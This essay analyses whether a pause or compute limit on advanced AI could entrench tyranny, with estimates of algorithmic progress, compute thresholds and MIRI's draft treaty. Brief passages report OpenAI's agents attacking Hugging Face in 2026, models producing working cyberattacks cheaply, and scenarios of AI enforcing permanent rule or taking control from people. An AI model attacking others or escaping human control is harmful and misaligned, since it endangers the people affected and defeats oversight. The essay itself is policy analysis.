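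The German example is evidence that a regime can affect people's attitudes for a generation after it falls. It does not show that a tyranny could be permanent, because the East German government lasted only about 40 years.

The argument also has a gap at an earlier step. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of Barnett's readers, replied that governments and their citizens would almost certainly give up the pause before accepting totalitarianism. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, so nobody should treat totalitarianism as a remote possibility. That's true, but many separate autocracies are very different from one world government, and each would have the same incentive as a democracy to break the ban. Barnett says his argument counts against a long pause whether the pause would fail or would succeed by oppressive means, but the difference is enormous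 for humanity's long-run future. A pause that collapses after 15 years might leave a hardware overhang and a lot of resentment, but it wouldn't leave a world government.

Barnett concedes that a global police state would be the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell far short of showing that, because the arguments for catastrophe were abstract and GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality about as well as an adult does. The evidence has since become less reassuring. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, a commenter on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, called the episode about the best warning that people were likely to get. Someone who now thinks catastrophe is imminent can accept all of Barnett's argument and still support the ban.

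### Why the rules might keep spreading

In 2023 Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, argued that governments were unlikely ever to agree on a global pause, and that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. She relied on Barnett for the second claim and focused on what would happen if only some countries paused.

Belrose expected illegal laboratories in the pausing countries to use hardware abroad, and the least cautious researchers to work for employers in countries without a pause. Belrose also expected the pausing countries to be tempted to attack as the rest of the world caught up. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

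She also pointed out that most proposals for a pause did not cover hardware research, because graphics processors have so many other uses. At the rate she cited, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. A pause on training alone therefore gets harder to enforce over time, but extending it to hardware affects people who have nothing to do with AI.

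Hanson reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, a 2026 post on Overcoming Bias. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a plausible range of threefold to thirtyfold. A regulator trying to control AI of a given ability would therefore have to cover more and more countries, companies and kinds of chip. Hanson also sees no clear line between AI and other software, and regulatory agencies tend to expand even when technology is stable, so he thinks an AI agency might end up regulating most software and hardware.

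The tenfold figure measures the cost of getting answers from a model, so it is less alarming for training than it sounds. An organisation that can afford to ask a model questions may be far from able to train one. Governments could also regulate only the most powerful AI at any given time and relax the rules for older systems. Hanson replies that if the rules held back the leading systems very much, more and more other developers could match them and would need regulating too. Even a light regime would soon have to bind many countries, which he thinks would "in effect require a world government".

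A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that countries have largely controlled nuclear weapons without one. A reply in the same discussion said that the ability and materials to make nuclear weapons have long been limited, far more so than those for AI. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* questions whether treaties deserve the credit. Four countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, in addition to the five nuclear states recognised at the time, and the article attributes much of the restraint among American allies to US protection.

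The nuclear case still undermines the claim that serious international limits always require a world government. Control has been far from perfect, since nine countries have nuclear weapons, but many others that could have built them have not. The comparison is most useful for large clusters of AI chips and offers little help with a model that fits on a gaming PC.

A rule that at first applied only to clusters of around 100,000 chips would affect few sites. Inspectors could visit them without reading anyone's email, and an agreement between the United States and China might cover most of them. The argument about tyranny therefore depends on how long the rule has to last. If researchers learned to control advanced AI within five years, governments could drop the rule before it reached household machines. Hanson thinks the word "pause" is misleading because he sees little sign that such an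 advance is near.

In *This Time Is Always Different*, another 2026 post, he adds that he knows of no committee that was given the power to block a major change until it seemed good and then allowed the change. Such committees have typically kept blocking. He calls the powers needed for a global pause "scary huge".

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

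A less prominent forum post by wolajacy (2026), *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues on economic grounds that restarting AI development after a pause would be hard. AI progress has depended on rapidly growing investment, and if a pause frightened investors away, development might have to wait for chips to get cheaper. That would be a long delay, but losing investors would not be enough to cause the outcome wolajacy fears, which is that superintelligence is never built.

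Grace's argument is convincing as long as future people remain free to change their minds, but it fails if the body enforcing the halt has become powerful enough to ignore them. Whether a halt could be permanent therefore depends largely on whether a government could stay in power permanently.

### What would make oppression permanent

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers whether a future totalitarian government might last forever, though none has come close. In the highlights he gave Econlib (2005), he writes that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to relatively normal lives and moved the country towards a market economy.

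In both countries, the dictator's death gave power to somebody who wanted to rule differently. Nazi Germany ended when foreign armies defeated it. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its subjects would have no freer country to escape to or compare with their own. In an extract published by Econlib (2008), Caplan warns that people who turn to world government to deal with catastrophic risks could easily prepare the way for totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. He estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

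Even without foreign enemies, a government's ruler would still die and its officials could still change sides. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues describe how AGI might solve those problems. They divide the task into preserving the government's goals, carrying them out faithfully, and preventing anyone from interfering.

A government could preserve its goals by storing an AI system, or perhaps an emulated human mind, that could judge new situations as the government's founders would have. Digital error correction would prevent the copies from degrading, and storing them in many places would protect them from accidents. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* compares this to Americans summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court, and treating their answers as final.

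To carry out those goals, the government could replace soldiers, police and officials with AI. The AI systems' values might change as the systems learned, so the government could regularly reset them to an earlier version, have other systems test them, or let many copies vote on difficult decisions. If that didn't work, it could forbid certain kinds of philosophical inquiry or stop technological progress so that its systems never faced anything unfamiliar. Stopping progress would also be risky, because the government might never develop the means to leave Earth.

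A government that already had unchallenged military and economic power could then use AI to watch everyone else cheaply. It would only need to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or settling beyond its reach. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years and plausibly trillions. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that better forecasting would help rulers avoid the mistakes that made earlier rulers lose power. If territory in space were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever first controlled a group of stars might keep them indefinitely.

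Finnveden and colleagues claim that all this would be technically feasible, not that anybody is likely to do it. They also assume that somebody has solved the problem of making AI do what its owners want. They think AI could permanently take control from people instead if nobody solves that problem and companies keep building more capable systems anyway.

### Whether a ban would remove the tool

These mechanisms weaken the argument that a ban on advanced AI would lead to permanent tyranny. A government that enforced the ban on everyone, including itself, wouldn't have AGI. It would depend on human police and officials, who can take bribes, refuse orders or side with a crowd, and its leaders would still grow old. The police state Barnett describes would then resemble past police states, which were terrible but didn't last.

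A ban on AGI would make permanent rule harder, but it might still be possible. AI can already transcribe speech and recognise faces, and a ban on larger training runs wouldn't take those abilities away. A government could combine them with informers, cameras and locked computers to make organised opposition much harder than it was in East Germany. Finnveden and colleagues also think that AI well below human level in some areas, or even the right combination of other technologies, might be enough for extreme stability.

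A government might also break its own ban. The agency that inspected data centres would know where all the chips were and could seize them. A secret training programme inside the enforcement agency would be especially dangerous, because no rival would have comparable AI and the agency would control the inspections that might otherwise expose the programme.

### Who keeps the machines

The political effects of a limit on computing depend on whom it binds. If no government, army or company can train a more powerful model, nobody gains a decisive advantage over the rest. But if the public has to give up powerful computers while governments or a few companies keep the best machines, the gap between rulers and everyone else grows. The government can then develop the systems that Finnveden and colleagues describe, while its opponents have neither the hardware to build their own nor the means to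 find out what it is doing.

Governments have a record of exempting themselves from the restrictions they impose. They regulated civilian nuclear technology strictly while racing to build nuclear weapons, and they have strong reasons to exempt military AI too. This makes it easier to see why Barnett and Scher rate harmful lock-in as a high risk if the US government takes over frontier AI and races ahead.

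A universal limit is much harder to arrange. Inspectors would need access to the most secret facilities of the most powerful countries, and an inspectorate strong enough to force those countries to comply would begin to look like the world government that critics fear. A country can impose a one-sided limit on its own citizens without other countries' agreement. The one-sided limit is therefore easier to enact, but it is also more likely to help a ruling group stay in power. One partial answer is for rival governments to inspect one another, so that each can detect cheating but none controls the whole system.

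Leaving AI unrestricted wouldn't necessarily keep power widely spread either, because training the best models costs far more than ordinary people can afford. Tom Davidson discusses how middle-ranking countries could protect themselves if the United States appeared to be on course for total global dominance through AI. He thinks they should first demand a pause or a slowdown. The United States might refuse, particularly if it thought the risk of losing control of AI was low, and a pause would only postpone the problem. He therefore suggests they also demand that any superintelligence refuse to crush other countries.

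In that situation, a limit on computing would protect other countries from domination. This seriously weakens the argument that restrictions lead to tyranny, because the worst case without restrictions may be just as permanent and wouldn't require anyone to agree to a world government. Open-weight models reduce the imbalance, but their lag of a few months might matter a great deal if AI were improving quickly, and the public would still lack the data centres to run many copies of them.

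### Losing the means of defence

Even without a tyrant, restricting computing could contribute to catastrophe by leaving people less able to deal with other dangers. Scientists use computers to design vaccines and track asteroids, and companies use them to find flaws in software before criminals do. Barnett notes that if a pause lasted for centuries, existential risks other than AI would become significant, and an external shock might eventually kill everybody.

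How much capacity the world would lose depends on the rule. A cap on AI training would leave existing computers free to model diseases or calculate orbits, but might prevent people from developing AI that could do this work much better. A ban on faster chips would hold scientific computing near its current level. Only a ban that also prevented people from replacing worn-out machines would make it decline. Finnveden and colleagues note that natural disasters large enough to threaten civilisation are rare, so a few years' delay would add little risk from asteroids or volcanoes. Engineered pandemics are a bigger worry because the people who might cause one could keep improving their methods while the defenders' computers did not improve.

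AI safety research could suffer too. Belrose argued that a pause would force researchers to test their ideas on models no more powerful than GPT-4. She cited as a warning the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study and, in her view, their largely theoretical work achieved very little. Hanson makes the same point in a note added to *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, arguing that people mostly learn to control things by observing examples and trying to control them.

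This was a stronger objection in 2023. Models have improved so much since then that researchers would have plenty to study even if nobody trained a more capable one. David Manheim, who debated Barnett at the time, also argued that a moratorium could allow further research and approve particular kinds of AI once experts knew how to use them safely. He compared this to banning nuclear tests while allowing laboratory work. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias thought nearly half the risk of an unregulated race came from careless mistakes that AI companies were making because they were in a hurry. If that's right, slower development would help even without a scientific breakthrough.

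Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three things that developers need: progress in making AI safe, good estimates of how dangerous it is, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, an AI company, but is giving his own views. His distinction helps explain why a permanent ban isn't the only alternative to a race. A government could have the ability to stop a training run without using it all the time, and a stop would do the most good if researchers used it to make AI safer and to improve their estimates of the danger.

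People might also lose the ability to defend themselves against their own governments. Doctorow wants owners to be able to see which programs are running on their devices and stop any that work against them. In 2011 human rights activists were already worried about PCs that would start only an operating system with an approved digital signature, because a repressive government could approve only systems with hidden surveillance. Doctorow also describes a memo in which the American film industry's trade association supported an internet piracy bill, arguing that its blocking measures would probably work because similar ones worked in Syria, China and Uzbekistan.

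Congress never passed that bill. But a government that required approval for every program could ban encrypted messaging and anonymous browsing along with dangerous AI, whereas a limit on large data centres would not give it that power.

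## Measurements of how much computing power dangerous AI needs

How long a limit could apply to data centres but not household computers depends on how quickly dangerous AI becomes easier to train. Analysts know fairly well how fast chips are getting cheaper, but their estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed AI capability falls by a factor of between about 2 and about 60 each year.

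Researchers measure how much compute AI needs to reach a given score on a test, but nobody has measured how much it needs to become dangerous. Anyone who wants to set a legal limit on compute therefore has to guess which score would be dangerous.

### Cheaper chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a slightly faster rate, with the price of a FLOP falling by 30% a year.

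If a rented H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. At these rates, ten years of cheaper chips would reduce that to between $4 million and $10 million, which a rich criminal could afford but a household couldn't. A law that banned runs of that size would still cover it, because cheaper chips don't change the number of FLOP. Better algorithms are a bigger problem for a regulator because they let people reach the same capability with a run below the limit.

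### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image-recognition system of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used test results from more than 200 language models dating from 2012 to 2023. The tests measure how well a model predicts the next piece of a standard text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues started from a known formula for a model's prediction error, L:

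L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that no model can remove, and the remaining letters are constants. The researchers treated each year of progress as if it multiplied N and D by fixed factors, then found the factors that best fitted the results. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, reaching the same error takes roughly a third as much compute each year.

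The paper's method assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any given date, which is false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article by one of the paper's authors, acknowledges researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. A later calculation with updated data widened the confidence interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

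Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used ordinary benchmarks instead, combining results from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score. They assumed that the score, C, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Only three such families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Together these imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Using k from a single family instead of the average gives a factor between 1 and 50, depending on the family.

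*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimate of how fast the training compute needed for a given level of capability is falling. For each of a series of scores on a combined benchmark, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, then measured how steeply their compute fell by release date. Between 2023 and 2025, the median fall was 16 times a year, while an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was about 60 times.

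The results for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, each based on eight models or fewer. One reader suspected that two models known for using a lot of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. Scher left them out and still got 16 and 44 times a year, and the reader withdrew the objection. The reader's own forecast for the following year implied a roughly 13-fold fall. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

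| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in training compute | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | None given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.8 to 5.3 times, later widened to 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Leading models on benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times, around an overall guess of 20 |
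| Epoch AI newsletter | All stages of training | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |

Agreement between estimates can be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third is based on the price of using models, not the compute needed to train them.

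### Why the estimates differ

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Scher measures how quickly developers can match something that already exists. Another measure is how much the best models would improve if algorithms got better and compute stayed the same. Catching up is usually easier than improving the best models, because followers know the goal is possible and often know roughly how the leader reached it.

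They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of the leader's larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with only 3% of its training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, but Scher included them. Including them is the right choice for a regulator worried about home computers, because people trying to copy a dangerous model would use whatever help they could get.

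The estimate of 3 times a year also leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason step by step. The Epoch AI newsletter cites a finding that early reasoning models gained about as much on some benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. Reasoning models do much more computation each time they answer a question, which offsets some of the saving in training compute.

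Benchmarks probably exaggerate progress too. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2, which learned mostly from random web pages, with the Chinese model Qwen3, whose developers gave it vast amounts of artificial maths, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 is much better at what benchmarks test, but Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure internet forums. The progress is still real, and knowledge of forums is unlikely to help anyone cause a catastrophe. But a fall in the computing power needed to pass maths tests may not extend to other tasks, such as planning a laboratory experiment.

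In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of better data and better model design. They compared designs ranging from GPT-2 to the much newer OLMo-2, and datasets ranging from a 2019 collection of pages linked on Reddit to a far larger and more carefully filtered one from 2025. On a naive reading of their result, better data accounted for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

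### Progress that depends on big computers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to find the inventions behind the gains. The researchers took a small Transformer, the kind of model behind modern chatbots, and replaced its modern features with older ones to see how much more compute it needed. Most features made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, cut the compute needed at small scale by a factor of only 7.9. The estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

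Gundlach and colleagues explain much of the gap by showing that a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to the amounts of computing used in 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 350. They can account for a total reduction by a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 per year, most of it from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

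This matters for legal limits because some measured progress doesn't reduce the compute needed to reproduce today's models. Suppose researchers invented the Transformer and then nothing else. As companies trained larger Transformers, the advantage over LSTMs would grow every year, and a researcher comparing the two would record rapid algorithmic progress. But matching a Transformer trained with 10²⁶ FLOP this year would still take 10²⁶ FLOP next year, unless somebody found a better method or better data.

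Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to computing budgets roughly 100,000 times as large as those of their biggest LSTM runs.

### What a research ban might do

Matthew Barnett expected a ban to slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues write that legal limits on compute may slow it substantially, because developers need large training runs to discover some improvements and to benefit from them. For example, training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time.

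A ban would also stop companies from producing new frontier models that others could use as teachers. It would discourage spending on data too, because few customers would pay as much as they do now to improve models they weren't allowed to train. One data company, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025, according to the Epoch AI newsletter.

But progress would continue, because researchers could still run small experiments, clean up data and distil open-weight models downloaded before the ban. The newsletter also points out that models improved over the past year even though training compute didn't grow much, which is some evidence against the view that compute is the main source of progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that AI might take over some of the research and speed it up. A government could ban the research as well as the large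 training runs, but it would then have to police publications, which worried Barnett.

No government has tried such a ban on AI research, so nobody has measured how much it would slow progress. Halving the speed of progress would be valuable because it would double the time until each date in the forecasts below.

### How a threshold could fall

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the requirement falls by a constant factor every year, the number of years until it reaches 10²² FLOP is

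log(10²⁶ ÷ 10²²) ÷ log(yearly factor)

That gives 8.4 years at a yearly factor of 3, 5.1 years at a factor of 6, and 2.2 years at a factor of 60. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of compute, assuming H100s run at 40% of their peak speed and a laptop does 10¹² FLOP per second.

| Compute needed | Hardware that could do it | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year | At 60 times a year |
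|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 H100s for 290 days | Today | Today | Today |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 H100s for 290 days | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 10²² FLOP | 8 H100s for 36 days | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | One laptop for a year | 13.6 years | 8.4 years | 3.7 years |

At 10²² FLOP, the job would fit on one server, below even the 16-chip limit in one draft treaty, but would take a laptop about 300 years. Even if the computing power needed fell sixfold each year, a control on data centres would not need to cover ordinary laptops for most of a decade, though it would have to cover very small clusters much sooner.

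The calculation assumes that the computing power needed keeps falling at the same rate, which is particularly doubtful at 60 times a year. Scher's data covers only about two and a half years, in which developers adopted reasoning and got much better at distillation, and they can't make those discoveries again. There may also be a minimum model size, since a model has to store its knowledge and a tiny one may not have room.

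It also assumes that small groups can get the necessary data and methods. A group that can distil a leading model may match it cheaply, but if nobody outside a secure laboratory can use that model, the group has to do much more of the work itself. The level of capability that counts as dangerous might also change. Hacking skills that are dangerous today might be harmless in five years if software companies fix the flaws those skills exploit.

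A sudden breakthrough could make the requirement fall much faster than any of these rates. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a discussion of a proposed agreement between the United States and China, one participant replies that new designs that work dramatically better with far less compute than frontier systems have been rare. This suggests that a breakthrough is unlikely in the next year, but it offers less assurance for a ban that has to last for decades.

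### What the brain suggests

The human brain provides a different kind of evidence about how little computing power dangerous AI might need. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods counts the signals that cross synapses, the connections between brain cells. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

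Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the nervous system whose work computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and used the physics of energy to set an upper limit. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These figures are for matching the brain's abilities, whereas the much higher ones in Gwern's essay include simulating its biology in detail.

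By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain has roughly the computing power of one H100, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, 30 years of learning, or about 10⁹ seconds, takes around 10²⁴ FLOP. This is why Barnett expects human-level AI to eventually be cheap to train. The total would be 10²² FLOP if the brain does 10¹³ FLOP per second, and 10²⁶ if it does 10¹⁷.

A regulator can't choose a threshold from a range that wide. Thirty years may also be the wrong period, because a baby's brain starts with a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. Models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP still can't do everything a person can, so today's methods are evidently less efficient than the brain in at least some respects. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how to write the software or how long that will take.

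Forecasts based on comparisons with the brain are also very sensitive to algorithmic progress. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's model, which used such comparisons, originally gave a median date of around 2050 for AGI. The Epoch AI newsletter reports an argument that this was more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated how quickly software would improve.

### Gaming cards and AI chips

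AI chips are very different from the hardware in phones and most laptops, but top gaming cards are much closer to them. Astral Codex Ten argues that limits on AI chips needn't affect ordinary people, because these are "special high-powered chips very different from normal consumer hardware" and an H100 costs $40,000. But by Nvidia's specifications, an RTX 5090 gaming card does about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, roughly a fifth of what an H100 does. Five would match the H100's arithmetic for about $10,000 at their launch price. Nvidia's newer data-centre chips are faster, but not by enough to put gaming cards in a different category.

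Gaming cards have less memory than data-center chips such as the H100 and are worse at working together. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. H100s in the same server can exchange data about seven times as fast as gaming cards connected through an ordinary PC. These limits matter much more for training a model than for running a finished one. With common methods, training takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so an RTX 5090 has room to train a model with about 2 billion parameters. Running a compressed model takes about half a byte per parameter, so the same card can run one with about 50 billion.

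Epoch AI's finding that a gaming card can run models as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier applies to running models, not training them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in Scher's analysis, is small enough to run on a gaming card when compressed. Its developers trained it with somewhat less than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of what they had used for a weaker model seven and a half months earlier. A single RTX 5090 running at 40% of its peak speed would take nearly 300 years to do the same training, even if it had enough memory.

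### Training across many sites

A group without a data centre could try to connect many smaller computers to train a model. In the simplest method, every machine keeps a copy of the model and trains it on different examples. The machines then exchange the parameter changes they calculated, average them, and start the next round with the same updated model.

Training a model across separate sites is difficult because of the amount of data they have to exchange. For a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 16 gigabytes. Two H100s in the same server could exchange that in well under a second, but a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need almost two hours, and a large training run has many thousands of rounds. Engineers can reduce the traffic by compressing the changes and letting each site do hundreds of rounds before sharing them,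 but the model learns less efficiently if they take this too far.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of the compute of a frontier model, and that it used AI chips in different places, not home computers. This doesn't show what is possible, because anyone with a large budget has little reason to struggle with slow connections while training in a data centre is legal, but would have a reason under a ban.

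The most ambitious version would use phones and personal computers. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, examined this for Plan A, the agreement it recommends in *AI 2040*. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that one frontier training run would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. There are perhaps nine billion phones and computers, so 5% is 450 million. If each could do 10¹² FLOP per second but spent 90% of its time waiting for data, together they would do about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, which is comparable to the largest runs for which outsiders have published estimates. Nobody could secretly use 450 million machines for three months, because their owners would notice the heat and the flat batteries.

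The number of machines needed for a given capability would fall along with the compute required. It would drop from 450 million to ten million in about 3.5 years if the compute required fell by a factor of 3 each year, or in just over two years if it fell by a factor of 6. Criminals have hijacked networks of around ten million computers before. Using a network of that size is conceivable, though it would still be hard to hide and even harder to train on.

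Growth in the number and power of household devices matters much less than algorithmic progress. At current rates, Astral Codex Ten expects the world's consumer computing power to double by the mid-2030s, when restrictions on consumer devices would be considered under Plan A. Algorithmic progress of 3 times a year has an equivalent effect in less than eight months, because it halves the computing power needed for a given capability.

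### Running a copied model

The falling thresholds apply to people who train a model themselves, but someone who copies a finished model can skip training. Running the copy takes far less compute. For example, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and uses 100 billion parameters for each word fragment would use about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write 50 fragments a second continuously for a year. That is roughly 1/300,000 of its training compute.

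The cost of running models is also falling quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price per token (a fragment of text) for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 40 each year. Scher cites a more careful study that accounts for how many tokens each model needs to finish a task, which found that the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Newer models often use more tokens because they write out more of their reasoning. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, costs about as much per token as the larger model it outperforms, but it uses so many more tokens that it costs more overall.

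Computing already costs too little to prevent some kinds of misuse. Scher cites an experiment in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 per success. Running large numbers of copies would take more hardware, but not always a large data centre. If arithmetic speed were the only limit, 25 H100s could run a thousand copies of the model with 100 billion active parameters, but delays in moving data through memory would probably make the number of H100s needed several times higher.

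A limit on training might keep a dangerous capability out of private hands for years if people could get it only by training a model from scratch. It would not do so once someone had leaked or stolen a trained model, since even one as large as Kimi K2 would fit on a portable drive that costs less than $100.

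## Draft treaties and scenarios that would limit computing

A few groups have drafted limits detailed enough for others to check the arithmetic, despite uncertainty about how much computing power dangerous AI needs. The drafts show what a restriction would require, but no government has adopted any of them, so they can't show that it would work.

The fullest treaty text is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under its fifteen articles, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI released the draft in November 2025, and Scher and colleagues republished it in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They admit that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist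 yet. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but might not be if governments wait.

### Sixteen chips

Article I bans the development of superintelligence, and Article II implements the ban by limiting the computation used in training. Training runs of less than 10²² FLOP would need no permission, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and larger runs would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed when the agreement began.

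The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that was close to the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a lower figure to leave some room for better algorithms.

Under Article IV, a developer planning a training run in the middle band would have to open all its code and training data to the agreement's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

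Inspectors can't count the FLOP in a building they don't know about, so Article V also limits hardware. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Each chip peaks at 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them running for a year would do

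16 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at 50% of their peak and use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. The table shows how long 16 chips would take to reach each limit on both assumptions.

| Limit | 16-bit arithmetic, 40% of peak | 8-bit arithmetic, 50% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts | 18 days | 7 days |
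| 10²³ FLOP, the most that anyone may add to an older model | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the most for any training run | 5 years | 2 years |

Training a banned model from scratch on 16 unmonitored chips would therefore be very slow, but the same chips could exceed the limit on further training within months. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these are free to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running these models, and rely on the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training to stop people from improving them much. They write that the chip limit might have to fall from 16 to eight for this to work, which would double the times in the table.

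Better algorithms would also weaken the hardware limit. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, that requirement would have to fall 500-fold before 16 chips could train the model in a year. This would take 5.7 years if it fell threefold each year, 3.5 years if it fell sixfold, and 18 months if it fell sixtyfold. The head of the inspectorate could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, agreed to keep it.

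### Finding the chips

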